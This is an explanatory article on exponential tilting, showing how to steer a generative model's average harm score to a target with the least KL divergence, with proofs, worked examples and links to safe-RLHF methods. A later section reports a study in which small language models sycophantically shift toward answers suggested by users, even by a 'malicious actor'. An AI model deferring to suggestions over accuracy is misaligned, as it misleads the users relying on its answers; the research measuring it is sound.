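# Exponential tilting: steering a generative model to a target average safety score with the least change in KL divergence

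## The task: changing a model's average score while changing the model as little as possible

Exponential tilting reweights a probability distribution so that the average of some quantity moves to a chosen value. It multiplies each outcome's probability by the exponential of a constant times the quantity, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Actuaries and statisticians have used it for decades. More recently, machine-learning researchers have applied it to generative models, which produce text, images or protein structures by sampling from a learned distribution. In this setting, the quantity can be a safety score. If a model's outputs are, on average, more harmful than its developer will accept, exponential tilting can bring the average down to a stated level while changing the model as little as possible.

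In *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) start from a trained base model, a statistic of its outputs and a desired average for that statistic. Many models may have the desired average, so the goal is to find the one closest to the base model in Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Their applications are protein design, image generation and language modelling, with models of up to nine billion parameters. The formulation is not specific to safety, but it applies unchanged when the statistic is a harm score.

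### The base model, the score and the target

A chatbot given the same prompt twice will usually produce two different replies. The underlying language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or word fragment), a sampler draws one, and the process repeats until the reply ends. The probability of a whole reply x, written p(x), is the product of the probabilities computed for its tokens. This distribution over complete replies, before any steering, is the base model p.

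The score S(x) is a number attached to each output. Usually a learned classifier supplies it, and here a higher number means a more harmful output. (Papers on diffusion models use "score" for the gradient of a log density, which is unrelated.) The average score under the base model weights each output's score by its probability:

E_p[S] = Σ p(x) · S(x), summing over all outputs x.

If the score is 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for the rest, this average is the probability of a harmful output. The same math therefore applies to both the mean harm rating and the share of harmful replies.

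The target level m is the average score that the steered distribution q should have. The requirement E_q[S] = m is a mean constraint, which applies to all the outputs together, whereas a pointwise constraint must hold for every output. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) gives the example of a model that must always write about sports and must mention a female character in half of its texts. The sports rule is a pointwise constraint. The rule about female characters is a mean constraint, because no single text can satisfy or violate it.

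A useless model can still meet a constraint on the average score. For example, a model that prints one bland sentence (score 0) four times out of five and one mildly rude sentence (score 1) the rest of the time has an average score of 0.20. A similar collapse occurred when Khalifa and colleagues trained several systems to produce "very positive" text. One baseline, whose training objective favoured the single most probable acceptable text, filled a corpus of 10,000 samples with the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism, and every copy passed the classifier. The task therefore also requires staying close to the base model, which provides the fluency and variety.

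### Measuring the change

The measure of closeness is the KL divergence of q from p:

KL(q||p) = Σ q(x) · log( q(x) / p(x) ).

KL(q||p) is the average, over outputs drawn from the steered model q, of the logarithm of each output's probability under q divided by its probability under p. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Someone who sees outputs from the steered model and wants to know whether they come from q or p gains, on average, KL(q||p) nats of evidence for q per output.

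KL divergence behaves like a distance in some respects, but it is not a metric, as Csiszar (1975) stresses in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*. One reason is that KL(q||p) and KL(p||q) generally differ. The order used here, with the steered model first, has two consequences for steering.

- If q gives any probability to an output that the base model can never produce, the ratio q/p is infinite there and so is the cost. Staying at a finite KL divergence means reweighting what the base model already does.
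- If q gives zero probability to something that the base model does produce, the cost stays finite. Deleting outputs is allowed, at a price. In the reverse order, KL(p||q), any such deletion would cost infinitely much.

A model that has collapsed to a single sentence x has a large KL divergence from the base model. The divergence is −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the base model produces x. If that probability is one in a billion, the divergence is about 21 nats.

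### The exponential tilt

The distribution that solves the problem has a simple form:

q_λ(x) = p(x) · exp(λS(x)) / exp(A(λ)), where A(λ) = log E_p[exp(λS)].

The constant λ is the tilt parameter. The model is unchanged at λ = 0, while a positive λ raises the average score and a negative one lowers it. The log-normaliser A(λ) only makes the probabilities sum to one. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) describes tilting as the "minimum-information way to enforce a moment constraint". "Moment constraint" is a statistical term, and here it means a constraint on the mean score.

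In the formula, each additional point of harm multiplies an output's weight by the same factor, exp(λ), so an output that scores 3 has its weight multiplied by exp(3λ). Two outputs with equal scores keep their relative odds, because the tilt depends on an output only through its score S. If the base model gave one harmless answer three times as often as another, the tilted model does too.

### A worked example with four harm scores

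Take a model whose replies to some fixed prompt receive harm scores of 0, 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. The average score is

0.20 × 1 + 0.08 × 2 + 0.02 × 3 = 0.42,

and the developer wants 0.20.

We can find λ by trial and error. The tilted average is 0.226 at λ = −0.5, above the target of 0.20, and 0.125 at λ = −1, well below it. Setting λ ≈ −0.602 gives 0.20. Each point of harm then multiplies a reply's weight by exp(−0.602) ≈ 0.548, so the four weights are 0.70, 0.1095, 0.0240 and 0.0033. Dividing each weight by the normaliser, their sum of about 0.837, gives the new probabilities 0.8365, 0.1309, 0.0287 and 0.0039.

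For the cost, the logarithms of the ratios q/p are 0.178, −0.424, −1.026 and −1.628. Averaging them under the new probabilities gives

0.1490 − 0.0555 − 0.0294 − 0.0064 ≈ 0.058 nats.

A quicker way to get the same value is to note that every log ratio equals λS(x) − A(λ), so their average is λm − A(λ) = −0.602 × 0.20 + 0.178 = 0.058. This is a small change in terms of evidence, since an observer would need about 17 replies, on average, to collect one nat of evidence for the tilted model. Even at this scale, the KL divergence differs between the two directions, with KL(p||q) equal to 0.075.

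(Four classes stand in for an enormous number of distinct replies. The simplification loses nothing for the tilt, because replies within a class keep their relative odds, and the comparisons below assume the same of the rivals.)

### Other ways to reach 0.20

A more obvious method is to cut the probability of all harmful replies in the same proportion. This method multiplies the probability of every non-zero class by 0.20/0.42 (about 0.476) and moves the removed probability to class 0. The average is then exactly 0.20, and the KL divergence from the original model is about 0.068 nats.

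A cruder method is to replace every reply that scores 2 or 3 with a harmless one. In this example, that also happens to give an average of exactly 0.20, with a KL divergence from the original model of about 0.107 nats.

| | Base model | Exponential tilt | Proportional cut | Blocking 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | 0.70 | 0.8365 | 0.8571 | 0.80 |
| Score 1 | 0.20 | 0.1309 | 0.0952 | 0.20 |
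| Score 2 | 0.08 | 0.0287 | 0.0381 | 0 |
| Score 3 | 0.02 | 0.0039 | 0.0095 | 0 |
| Average score | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| KL(q\|\|p), in nats | 0 | 0.058 | 0.068 | 0.107 |

The proportional cut reduces replies at score 1 and score 3 by the same proportion, although removing a reply at score 3 lowers the average three times as much. The tilt reduces the severe replies more, leaving about 4 in a thousand at score 3 compared with 9 or 10 under the proportional cut, but it leaves more replies at score 1. Its KL divergence is only about 15% lower, but the next section proves that no other distribution with the same average can do better.

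Many people would prefer blocking because it removes the severe replies altogether and the tilt does not. The mean constraint does not measure that advantage, since all three steered models average 0.20 and so satisfy it equally well. A developer who needs a guarantee about the worst replies needs a pointwise constraint, because the tilt does not provide that guarantee.

Which change is smallest also depends on how distance is measured. Total variation distance measures how much probability has to move from some outputs to others. Blocking moves 0.10, the tilt about 0.14 and the proportional cut about 0.16, so blocking is the smallest change by this measure. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, while studying what the internal features of an image-recognition model respond to. Their score is the activation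 of a feature, their base distribution is that of natural images, and they want to raise the average activation. They compare the tilt with a hard cutoff, which discards everything below a threshold and rescales the rest, and prove that the tilt never has a higher KL divergence than a cutoff with the same average. In a toy model, a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, the tilt was also closer in total variation, at 0.15 against 0.20 for the lowest target they tried and 0.51 against 0.62 for the highest. That total-variation result doesn't hold in general, since the order reverses in the four-score example.

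Smith and colleagues choose KL divergence because, among many possible notions of distance, it is tractable for several classes of generative models. A better reason may be that KL divergence is large when a model collapses to a single sentence. Neither reason shows that a nat of divergence corresponds to a fixed loss of usefulness, and it probably does not.

### Origins

In 1932 the actuary Fredrik Esscher used exponential tilting to estimate the probability that an insurer's total claims would exceed some large amount x. The standard approximation of the time worked well near the mean of a distribution and badly in the tail, so he tilted the distribution until its mean was x and applied the approximation there. Kremer, in *A Characterization of the Esscher-Transformation*, concedes that this step looks "a little bit artificial" at first sight, then shows that Esscher's distribution is the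 closest to the original, in KL divergence, among all those whose mean is at least x. Esscher himself had not been trying to minimise anything. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a general rule of inference: choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that agree with the known constraints. Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, traces the idea to Jaynes's discovery of Claude Shannon's information theory in the Princeton library as a graduate student. Maximising entropy is the same as minimising KL divergence from a uniform base distribution, and Solomon Kullback's 1959 book on information theory and statistics treated the same problem for any base distribution. Kremer presents his own theorem as a light rewording of one of Kullback's. In 1975 Csiszar recast the problem as geometry, with KL divergence in place of squared distance. The solution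 is then the projection of the base distribution onto the set of distributions that meet the constraints, which he named the I-projection. Khalifa and colleagues applied these ideas to a neural language model in 2020, when they trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to approximate a tilted version of itself. To their knowledge, theirs was the first framework for controlled text generation to handle mean and pointwise constraints together.

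### From four classes to a real model

With four classes the whole calculation fits on an index card. A real model has more possible replies than anyone could list, and each line of the arithmetic becomes a job of its own. Once the proof that the tilt is optimal is in place, the work runs in this order:

1. Turn the safety requirement into a mean constraint, which means choosing the score and the target level.
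2. Check that the base model can reach the target by reweighting at all.
3. Compute the tilt parameter from a finite sample of outputs.
4. Produce outputs from the tilted distribution, either by sampling without retraining or by training a new model to match it.
5. Where failures are too rare to study directly, tilt the other way, toward harm, in order to find and count them.
6. Judge whether the steered model is in fact safer, which a lower average score does not settle.

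## Why the closest distribution with a given average is an exponential tilt

In the four-score example, the tilt had a smaller KL divergence than two alternatives, but infinitely many other distributions also average 0.20. We can derive the tilt using Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for minimising a quantity under constraints. A second argument then shows that every other distribution with the same average has a larger KL divergence.

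### Deriving the form

The unknowns are the probabilities q(x), one for each output. They must sum to one, and the average score must equal m. The method gives each constraint a multiplier (μ for the sum, λ for the average) and looks for the point where the combined expression

L = Σ q(x) · log( q(x) / p(x) ) − λ( Σ q(x)S(x) − m ) − μ( Σ q(x) − 1 )

stops changing when any single q(x) changes slightly. Setting the derivative with respect to q(x) to zero gives

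log( q(x) / p(x) ) + 1 − λS(x) − μ = 0,

so q(x) = p(x) · exp(λS(x)) · exp(μ − 1). The last factor is the same for every output, and since the probabilities sum to one it must equal exp(−A(λ)). The result is the tilt, and the tilt parameter λ turns out to be the multiplier on the mean constraint. The exponential comes from the logarithm in KL divergence: the log ratio of new to old probability has to be a linear function of the score.

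Mandal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Generating DDPM-Based Samples from Tilted Distributions*, do the same calculation without a target average. They maximise the average of a function Φ minus the KL divergence from the base distribution. The solution is the base distribution multiplied by exp(Φ) and rescaled, which is q_λ when Φ = λS. Fixing a target average score therefore leads to the same family of distributions as fixing the weight λ on the score relative to the KL divergence.

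The Lagrange calculation leaves two gaps. The derivative can be zero at a maximum or a saddle point as well as at a minimum. The calculation also requires every q(x) to be positive, so it excludes distributions that give some outputs zero probability, such as the one the blocking rule produces.

### The proof

Take any distribution q, and any λ for which A(λ) is finite. The log ratio of q to p splits into two parts:

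log(q/p) = log(q/q_λ) + log(q_λ/p) = log(q/q_λ) + λS − A(λ).

Averaging both sides under q gives

KL(q||p) = KL(q||q_λ) + λE_q[S] − A(λ).

Suppose that q_λ has mean m, and compare all the distributions q with that mean. The last two terms are fixed at λm − A(λ) for all of them, so only KL(q||q_λ) varies. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q = q_λ. The tilt is therefore the unique minimiser, and the minimum of the full sum is λm − A(λ). This holds whenever some λ gives the mean m, but for certain targets none does.

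The only fact used without proof is that KL divergence is never negative. This follows from the inequality log t ≤ t − 1, which is an equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q_λ(x)/q(x) and averaging under q gives −KL(q||q_λ) ≤ 0.

The same argument applies when a developer wants an average of *at most* m. When λ is negative, a distribution with an average below m has λE_q[S] above λm, so by the identity its KL divergence from the original model is greater than λm − A(λ), the divergence of the tilted distribution whose average is exactly m.

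When q has mean m, the identity becomes

KL(q||p) = KL(q||q_λ) + KL(q_λ||p),

which resembles Pythagoras' theorem, with the right angle at the tilt. In the four-score example the proportional cut is 0.010 nats away from the tilt, the tilt is 0.058 nats away from the base model, and the sum is the 0.068 nats found directly. For blocking, the sum is 0.049 + 0.058 = 0.107. The extra cost of a rival is exactly its divergence from the tilt.

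Khalifa and colleagues use a more general version that allows several scores at once. The exponent becomes λ₁S₁ + λ₂S₂ + …, and each step of the proof still holds. Their version also allows pointwise constraints, by first giving zero probability to any output that no acceptable distribution could produce.

These results all consider every possible distribution, but a neural network with a given architecture can represent only some distributions. Smith and colleagues note that the tilt may not be one of them, though they expect an expressive network to come close to it.

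### The cost of moving the average

The log-normaliser A(λ) contains the rest of the information about a tilt. Differentiating it once gives

A′(λ) = Σ p(x)S(x)exp(λS(x)) / Σ p(x)exp(λS(x)),

which is the average score under q_λ. Differentiating again gives the average of S² under q_λ minus the square of the average of S, which is the variance of the score under q_λ. A variance is positive unless all outputs have the same score, so the tilted mean rises steadily with λ and two values of λ never give the same mean.

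Statisticians call A the cumulant generating function of the score, because its derivatives at zero are the mean, the variance and the higher cumulants. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2023) uses A(λ)/λ as a training loss, with each training example's loss as the score. A(λ)/λ tends to the average loss as λ approaches zero, to the largest loss as λ goes to infinity, and to the smallest as λ goes to minus infinity. The paper's experiments use this training loss to make training more or less sensitive to outliers.

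The smallest possible cost of reaching each target forms a curve:

I(m) = the largest value of λm − A(λ), over all λ.

Since KL(q||q_λ) cannot be negative, the identity shows that any distribution with mean m has a KL divergence of at least λm − A(λ) from the original model. This lower bound holds for every λ, including values whose tilt does not have mean m. In the example, the bound is 0.042 nats at λ = −1 and 0.056 nats at λ = −0.5. It is largest at λ ≈ −0.602, where it reaches 0.058 nats and the tilt attains it. Finding the largest bound is the dual problem, which has only one unknown, no matter how many outputs the model can produce.

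The tilt parameter λ for a target average m is the slope, at m, of the minimum KL divergence as a function of the target. This minimum is λm − A(λ), where λ depends on m. When we differentiate it with respect to m, the terms that involve the change in λ cancel because A′(λ) = m, which leaves λ, in nats per unit of average score. At the target of 0.20, lowering the average by another 0.01 raises the minimum divergence by about 0.006 nats. The first such step, from 0.42 to 0.41, raises it by only about 0.0001 nats.

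For small shifts the curve is close to a parabola:

I(m) ≈ (change in mean)² / (2 · variance of the score under the base model).

The base variance in the example is 0.524, so the rule gives 0.22² / 1.047 ≈ 0.046 nats, while the exact value is 0.058. The estimate is too low because the variance shrinks to 0.241 as the average moves to the target, and moving the average takes more KL divergence when the score varies less. Making the model more harmful by the same amount, which raises the average to 0.64, takes only about 0.040 nats, so here the rule's estimate is too high. It takes less because the tilt shifts probability toward the distribution's long tail.

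### What other measures of change would give

With a uniform base distribution, the tilt is the maximum-entropy distribution that Jaynes's rule selects. Many textbook distributions arise this way. *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability* (Van Campenhout and Cover, 1981) lists the normal distribution (for a given variance), the exponential distribution (for a given mean of a positive quantity) and the density of the atmosphere at each height (for a given mean potential energy). A uniform base would be useless for a language model because nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish.

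Reversing the order of the two distributions changes the answer. Minimising KL(p||q) with the same mean constraint gives

q(x) = p(x) / (1 + c(S(x) − m)),

where the constant c plays the part of λ. Each additional point of harm now increases a divisor by a fixed amount, where the tilt multiplies the weight by a fixed factor. Abbas, Cadenbach and colleagues, in *A Kullback–Leibler View of Maximum Entropy and Maximum Log-Probability Methods*, trace two established methods to this asymmetry. With a uniform base, one order gives the maximum-entropy distribution and the reverse order gives the distribution with the greatest average log-probability.

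Another common measure is the chi-squared divergence, Σ (q − p)²/p. Its minimiser multiplies each probability by a linear function of the score:

q(x) = p(x) · ( 1 + (m − E_p[S]) · (S(x) − E_p[S]) / Var_p[S] ).

This formula uses only the mean and variance of the score, so there is no parameter to search for. In the example, it works for targets down to about 0.217. It fails at a target of 0.20 because the multiplier for score 3 is −0.084, and a probability cannot be negative. The true minimiser at that target gives score 3 zero probability and uses a refitted line to set the multipliers for the other scores.

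Both of these minimisers and the tilt belong to one family, in which q/p is a linear function of the score raised to the power 1/(α − 1). Setting α = 2 gives the linear form, α = 0 gives the reciprocal form, and as α approaches 1 the power turns into an exponential. Mandal and colleagues obtain the power form from two generalisations of KL divergence, named after Alfréd Rényi and Constantino Tsallis. Their printed formula for the Tsallis case has a sign slip and an inverted exponent, but the corrected minimiser has the same power form. At a target of 0.20 the three minimisers are:

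| | Chi-squared (α = 2) | KL(q\|\|p), the tilt (α = 1) | KL(p\|\|q) (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | 0.825 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Score 1 | 0.149 | 0.131 | 0.119 |
| Score 2 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.032 |
| Score 3 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| KL(q\|\|p), in nats | 0.063 | 0.058 | 0.059 |

The distributions are close except at the worst score, 3. A developer who cares most about removing replies with that score might well choose chi-squared and accept about a tenth more KL divergence. With a gentler target, though, chi-squared's linear form would leave some of those replies in place too.

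Minimizing total variation distance gives a quite different solution. The smallest change that lowers the average takes probability from the replies with the highest scores and moves it to replies that score zero, which in the example is exactly the blocking rule. But total variation is the same whether the 0.10 is spread over all harmless replies or given entirely to one stock refusal. Users notice that difference, and KL divergence reflects it. If the base model would produce the refusal one time in a billion, giving it the whole 0.10 raises the divergence from 0.107 nats to about 1.84.

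### Conditioning on the average

The strongest mathematical argument for KL divergence starts from a problem that does not mention it. Draw n independent replies from the base model, and keep the batch only if its scores average exactly 0.20. What does a single reply from a surviving batch look like? For the four-score example the answer is a matter of counting:

| Replies in the batch | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
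|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.824 | 0.153 | 0.024 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.831 | 0.140 | 0.026 | 0.002 |
| 40 | 0.834 | 0.135 | 0.028 | 0.003 |
| The tilt | 0.836 | 0.131 | 0.029 | 0.004 |

A batch of five can average 0.20 only if four replies score 0 and one scores 1. Among batches with the target average, the distribution of a single reply approaches the tilt as the batch size grows. This is the conditional limit theorem, which Van Campenhout and Cover prove by tilting.

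The proof has two steps. The first covers the case where the required average already equals the mean of the distribution. In a large batch, conditioning on that average has almost no effect on the distribution of a single draw, because the other n − 1 draws are about equally likely to make up the rest of the total whatever the first draw was. The second step handles any other required average by tilting the distribution until its mean equals that average. Tilting multiplies the probability of a whole batch by exp(λ × total score) and a constant. Batches with the same total receive the same factor, so their relative odds do not change. Conditioning the base model on an average of 0.20 is therefore the same as conditioning the tilted model on its own mean, which leaves the tilted distribution of a single draw almost unchanged.

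The probability that n draws from p have the composition q falls off roughly as exp(−n · KL(q||p)), so among batches with the required average, the composition with the smallest divergence dominates. In batches of 1,000 replies that average 0.20, the proportions produced by the proportional cut are tens of thousands of times less likely than those produced by the tilt. If m is below the base mean and I(m) is the smallest divergence that gives an average of m, the probability that n replies from the base model average m or less is at most exp(−n · I(m)), and for large n it decays at this exponential rate. For 100 replies and a target of 0.20, the bound is about 0.003. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (Yu, 2022) derives the classical theorems behind these statements from properties of entropy, and *Deviations Lower Bounds and Conditional Principles* (Cattiaux and Gozlan) gives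 bounds for finite n.

The theorem holds only under certain conditions. A Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that it has no mean, and Van Campenhout and Cover find that conditioning its draws on any average has no effect in the limit. A classifier with bounded scores avoids this problem. Conditioning on an exact average can also fail for arithmetical reasons. If the possible scores are 0, π and 5, a batch can average exactly π only if every draw is π. Conditioning on a range avoids this problem, and if the average must lie between a and b, both below the base mean, the limit is the tilt with mean b.

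Csiszar's *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem* (1984) extends the result to general convex sets of distributions, including sets that contain no closest member. It also shows that any fixed number of replies from a batch that meets the condition behave, in the limit of large batches, like independent draws from the closest distribution. Replies within a conversation, however, depend on one another. *Conditional Limit Theorems under Markov Conditioning* (Csiszar, Cover and Choi, 1987) treats the simplest dependent case, a Markov chain, in which each draw depends only on the one before. When the chain is conditioned on the average of a function of neighbouring pairs, the limit is still the closest to the original in KL divergence, now measured per step, but it is another Markov chain rather than a tilt of the distribution of a single draw.

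This result supports using KL divergence for steering because it arrives at the tilted model without anyone choosing a distance. The tilted model behaves as the base model does when the average score of its replies happens to reach the target, with no other change. The result does not show that a developer should want this behaviour. Filtering replies one at a time is also a form of conditioning, and it leads to blocking. The result also depends on what the conditioning applies to. *Conditioning by Rare Sources* (Grendar, 2006) considers uncertainty about which source produced the data, and conditions on the source belonging to a set that is improbable given the data. The limit again minimises a divergence, but a different one, and its solutions lie outside the exponential family.

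### Consistency axioms and tractability

A second argument starts from the properties an updating method should have. In *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (1980), Shore and Johnson consider methods that take a distribution and some new constraints and return an updated distribution. They require the answer to be unique and independent of the choice of coordinates. They also require a method to give the same result whether it treats independent systems separately or jointly, and likewise for separate subsets of outcomes. They conclude that minimising KL divergence is the only method that meets these requirements, apart from methods that always give the same answers as it does.

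The requirement about independent systems is the one that most distinguishes KL divergence from other divergences. If two unrelated replies have separate targets for their average scores, minimising KL divergence jointly multiplies their joint probability by exp(λ₁S₁ + λ₂S₂), which is the product of the two separate tilts. Minimising chi-squared divergence jointly gives a factor that is linear in S₁ and S₂, whereas the product of the two separate factors also contains a term in S₁S₂. The joint solution therefore makes the replies correlated, although nothing in the targets connects them.

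In *Comments on and Correction to "Axiomatic Derivation..."*, Johnson and Shore (1983) acknowledged that their axioms do not imply the result for discrete outcomes, which include text. They fixed this by adding a fifth axiom, which is easy to accept for steering: if the existing distribution already satisfies the new constraints, it should not change.

Uffink's objection is harder to answer. In *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1995), he argues that the reasonable part of the consistency axioms allows a one-parameter family of methods rather than a single one. The family is related to the Rényi divergences and includes KL divergence. The chi-squared example shows how more than one divergence can satisfy the axioms. Suppose the method considers only joint distributions in which the two replies are independent. Then 1 plus the joint chi-squared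 divergence is the product of the corresponding quantities for the two replies, so minimising jointly gives the same result as minimising separately, and chi-squared passes the test. Replies in two separate chats are independent anyway, because the sampler draws them separately, so the axiom has little force for them. It has more force between the parts of one long reply, where nothing enforces independence.

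In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, Uffink also criticizes Jaynes's argument for turning data into constraints on expected values. This criticism matters to a statistician who wants to infer a distribution from an observed average, but it does not affect a developer who decides that the average should be 0.20.

Csiszar, in *Why Least Squares and Maximum Entropy?*, derives KL divergence from different postulates, which make the assumptions easier to see. One natural postulate restricts the choice to f-divergences, which average some function of the ratio q/p. Another restricts it to Bregman divergences, such as squared Euclidean distance, which measure the gap between a convex function and its tangent. KL divergence belongs to both classes, but either postulate alone leaves many other measures to choose from.

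Smith and colleagues give tractability as their reason for using KL divergence, and for a language model it is a good one. The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so we can estimate the KL divergence by sampling from the steered model and averaging log(q/p), without knowing the normaliser. Estimating chi-squared divergence the same way means averaging q/p itself, which can vary by many orders of magnitude over a long text, so a handful of samples may determine the whole estimate. The KL minimiser is also convenient because its weights are always positive and it has one unknown per constraint.

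## Turning a safety requirement into a mean constraint

A requirement such as "the assistant should rarely give dangerous advice" does not by itself determine a tilt. The developer has to choose a score, decide whether the target is an exact level or a ceiling, and specify which prompts the average covers. The developer also has to decide whether to make the model more helpful at the same time. Each choice changes the steered model, sometimes substantially.

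### A flag, a probability or a logit

The simplest score is a flag, 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other, whose average is the harm rate. If the base model's harm rate is h, the tilted model's is

h · exp(λ) / (1 − h + h · exp(λ)).

The odds of a harmful reply, h/(1 − h), are therefore multiplied by exp(λ), and the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) move by exactly λ. This gives the tilt parameter without any search:

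λ = log( m/(1 − m) ) − log( h/(1 − h) ).

For example, reducing the harm rate from 30% to 5% requires λ = −2.944 + 0.847 ≈ −2.10. Replies with equal scores keep their relative odds, so the proportions within the harmful and harmless classes do not change. If a mild insult and a death threat are both flagged, they become less likely by the same factor. In the four-score example, flagging every non-zero score would make the tilt the same as the proportional cut.

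Most classifiers compute a probability of harm s, between 0 and 1, usually from its log-odds, or logit, log(s/(1 − s)). The two scales rank replies identically but lead to different tilts. Doubling every score only halves λ, and adding a constant to every score changes nothing because it cancels in the normaliser. A nonlinear increasing rescaling, such as converting probabilities to logits, changes the tilt because it changes the relative sizes of the gaps between scores.

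Suppose a model gives four kinds of reply to some prompt, and compare two tilts that both bring the average classifier probability down from 0.110 to 0.05:

| Kind of reply | Classifier probability | Base model | Tilt on the probability | Tilt on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.337 | 0.431 |
| Ordinary answer | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.599 | 0.503 |
| Borderline answer | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.052 | 0.051 |
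| Clearly harmful answer | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| KL(q\|\|p), in nats | | 0 | 0.039 | 0.060 |

On the probability scale, refusals and ordinary answers have almost the same score, so the tilt barely changes the ratio between them. On the logit scale, their scores differ by 3.0, compared with 3.9 between an ordinary answer and a borderline one. The logit tilt therefore produces many more refusals than the probability tilt, although it also produces a slightly higher share of clearly harmful answers.

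*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about rewards. When training also penalises KL divergence, the exact reward values matter, and capping them still leaves the developer to choose their spacing within the bounds. The best spacing can also depend on how the developer samples from the model afterwards, such as by drawing several replies and keeping the best. *InfAlign* (2024) proves that for any such procedure, there is a transformed reward whose ordinary KL-penalised optimum is the right model for that procedure.

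The scale also determines what the average means. If a classifier is calibrated, so that 20% of the replies it scores at 0.2 are harmful, its average probability is the harm rate. An average logit has no such interpretation. An exact tilt on a single prompt preserves calibration because it keeps the relative odds of replies with equal scores.

This matters in practice because several well-known methods put their limit on something close to a logit. Safe RLHF, which trains a model to be helpful under a limit on harm, uses a learned cost. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how part of the training fits this cost to human labels of "safe" and "unsafe", so that a cost of 0 corresponds to even odds. The usual limit is an average cost of at most 0. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*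 (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two replies with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model passes, but the second reply is unsafe. If the costs are read as logits, the replies' probabilities of being unsafe are about 0.00005 and 0.993, and the average is near 50%, which is too high to call the model safe.

Peng and colleagues call this problem "safety compensation", since very safe replies make up for unsafe ones. They also produced it in training, starting from a model whose average cost was already under the limit even though nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Further training under the average limit didn't make the model safer, because it already met the limit. They fix this by replacing each cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging, so that a very safe reply can't offset an unsafe one. Fine-tuning with this score reduced the number of unsafe replies.

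Requiring the average of max(C, 0) to be 0 amounts to a pointwise constraint, because a single reply with positive cost would push the average above 0. The tilt reaches that target only in the limit as λ goes to minus infinity, where it becomes the blocking rule. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that a constraint on every possible reply is hard to impose on a neural network, which is why many methods constrain the average instead. A small positive target for the average of max(C, 0) is a reasonable compromise, because it allows some harm but doesn't let very safe replies cancel it out.

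### Using the log-odds shift as a measurement

The log-odds rule also works in reverse. The shift in an outcome's log-odds after some change measures how strongly that change pushed the model toward the outcome. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju et al., 2026) applies this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Its flag is 1 if the model picks the answer that the user suggested, whether or not that answer is correct.

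The researchers tested three small reasoning models: Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B. Each model received 800 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of academic knowledge, first alone and then with a sentence such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)". In other runs, the suggestion came from a friend or a professor. To estimate the answer probabilities, they sampled 500 complete reasoning attempts per question and condition (200 for SmolLM3).

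The dog's opinion raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by an average of 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma. The professor's raised them by 3.86 and 3.42. A shift of 2.40 raises an answer's probability from 25% to 79%. The average shift was roughly the same for initial probabilities between 10% and 90%. Regressing the log-odds with a hint on the log-odds without one gave slopes between 0.92 and 1.09, where 1 would mean a constant shift.

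If a hint acts as a tilt on the flag, it should leave the relative odds of the other three answers unchanged. Fitting one tilt for each question and source removed 95–99% of the KL divergence between the hinted and unhinted answers. This somewhat overstates how well the theory fits, because the fitted tilt matches the probability of the suggested answer exactly, and the other answers contribute little to the divergence once the suggested one dominates. Guo and colleagues compared the other answers directly and found small distortions. In Qwen, odds of 3 to 1 between two of them became about 3.5 to 1.

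As a harder test, the researchers predicted responses that they had not used in the fit. They estimated how suggestible a model was on each question from its responses to two sources, then predicted its answers under the third. In Qwen, the average error was 0.015 nats, compared with 0.057 when they assumed that a source shifts every question equally. The improvement was similar in Gemma and somewhat smaller in SmolLM3.

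Because the shift is in log-odds, we can compare it with the shift given by Bayes' rule. Suppose the prompt describes a predictor that is right 25% of the time on four-option questions and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. Its suggestion carries no information, so the shift should be zero. Guo and colleagues measured shifts of 2.70 in Qwen and 1.59 in Gemma. Even a suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" produced an average shift of +0.44 in both models. All of these models have two to four billion parameters, and it is unknown whether much larger ones follow the same pattern.

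### An exact level or a ceiling

Requiring a harm rate of "exactly 5%" or "at most 5%" leads to the same tilt when the base model's rate is above 5%, but not when it is below. For a base model with a harm rate of 1%, an exact target of 5% gives λ ≈ +1.65, which raises the harm rate fivefold, with a KL divergence of 0.041 nats from the base model. A ceiling of 5% gives λ = 0 and leaves the model unchanged.

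With a ceiling, the solution satisfies three conditions:

λ ≤ 0, E_q[S] ≤ m, λ · ( E_q[S] − m ) = 0.

The last condition, called complementary slackness, means that either the steered model's mean score equals the ceiling or there is no tilt. The only change to the computation is that the search for λ covers zero and negative values.

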